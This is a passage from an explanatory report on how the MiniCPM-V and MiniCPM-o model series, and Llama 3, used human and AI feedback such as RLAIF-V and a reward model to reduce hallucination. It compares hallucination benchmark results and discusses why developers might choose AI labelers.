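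The developers of MiniCPM-V 4.5 also had people check labels. They assembled 658,000 examples for a separate stage of reinforcement learning, mostly questions about mathematics, tables, charts and general reasoning. After finding severe label errors in many open mathematics datasets, they inspected a small subset of each dataset, much like an anchor set, and cleaned the data with human help. The paper doesn't describe similar checks for the AI verdicts used to reduce hallucination.

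The same stage used a reward model that, according to Yu and colleagues, had learned from human preference data. Its score was one part of the total reward:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{rep}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tilde{R}_{\text{rm}}$$

- $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a correct final answer.
- $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required format.
- $R_{\text{rep}}$ penalizes repetition.
- $\tilde{R}_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average for answers to the same prompt.

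An answer that the reward model scores one standard deviation above average thus gains half a point.

The phrase "human preference data" only partly describes the training data for *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which Yu and colleagues cite. That data combined three open datasets with in-house annotations. The only open dataset described as human-preferred has 80,000 pairs, all text. RLAIF-V has 83,132 AI-labeled pairs about images, and LLaVA-Critic has 113,000 examples with images.

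If the developers used this reward model, RLAIF-V labels influenced MiniCPM-V 4.5 in two ways. They helped train the reward model, and new labels made by the same method supplied the DPO pairs. If both sets of labels shared a mistake, such as a tendency to accept wrong counts, training could reinforce it twice. A reader who saw only the phrase "human preference data" would probably assume that the reward model was an independent human check.

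Meta gave people a more direct role in Llama 3, according to its 2024 technical report. Annotators chose between answers about images and could edit the one they preferred. In the kitchen example, someone who preferred answer B could change the counter from black to white, so that training would not reward the wrong color. This combines a ranking with a correction, but it doesn't produce the same kind of pair as RLHF-V, because the edited B would still differ from A in wording throughout.

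### Less detail about the 2026 releases

MiniCPM-o 4.5, which can watch, listen and speak at the same time, is the latest release in its series whose developers describe the feedback they used. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *MiniCPM-o 4.5* that they fine-tuned the model on a large set of instructions, then on a high-quality set annotated by people, and ended training with RLAIF-V. They also built scenarios by hand to teach it tasks such as describing a live scene or giving a reminder unprompted.

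Cui and colleagues report that feedback on still images, from RLAIF-V, also reduced hallucination when the model responded to live video. If so, labelers could save work by checking still images instead of video. But their main streaming result is a 54.4% win rate on LiveSports-3K-CC, a test without sound of how well a model responds to continuous video. A win rate doesn't measure how often the model described something that wasn't there, or how much RLAIF-V contributed.

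On MMHal-Bench, 24.3% of MiniCPM-o 4.5's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 23.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29.9% for Qwen3-VL 8B and 34.7% for InternVL3.5 8B. The gap between MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-VL 8B amounts to five or six answers. The older MiniCPM-V 4.5 had a rate of 19.4%, but it used step-by-step reasoning while MiniCPM-o 4.5 answered directly, so the difference is not evidence that the newer model hallucinates more.

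The model card for the next release, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4.6*, gives instructions for running the model and results on general tests. It mentions RLHF-V and RLAIF-V only in a list of the team's other projects, and it doesn't explain whether or how the developers trained this model to hallucinate less. The model is widely used, with more than 670,000 downloads in a month listed on the card.

ModelBest released MiniCPM-V 4.7 in two sizes on October 13, 2026. News coverage focused on efficiency. *面壁智能发布新一代端侧多模态大模型* (可, 2026) reported that the larger version has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time and runs in about 3 gigabytes of memory. *端侧AI的普惠时代已开启* (张, 2026) explained that it saves time by loading the parts it will need next while still computing. Neither article covers preference training, so they don't show whether the team still uses RLAIF-V.

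### Reasons for choosing AI feedback

Yao and colleagues list two advantages of comparing the trained model's own answers: they are uniform in style and on-policy. Both advantages hold whether a human or an AI judges the answers. The reason to use an AI labeler in particular is that it can supply feedback at scale.

The MiniCPM-V team released MiniCPM-V 2.0 and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 about a month apart. Collecting new human corrections for each would have been hard on that schedule, even apart from the cost.

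Licensing may also have influenced the choice of feedback. OpenBMB publishes its models' weights, and it released those of MiniCPM-V 4.6 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. A team that does this can avoid a proprietary provider's terms of use by getting its labels from an open model. A developer could therefore reasonably choose AI feedback even if human corrections reduced hallucination slightly more.

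Published reports are also a selected sample, because a team that saw no improvement from AI feedback has little reason to write about it, and a company may keep its annotation methods secret. The MiniCPM reports show that AI feedback can be part of training a competitive model for several generations, but most of these releases come from a single team, so they are not evidence of how many developers use it.

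The most useful addition to such reports would be hallucination test results from before and after the feedback stage. Developers could produce these with little extra work, since they normally save a copy of the model before that stage. Separate results for objects, counts, directions and text would also show whether AI feedback had reduced the errors that AI labelers tend to miss.
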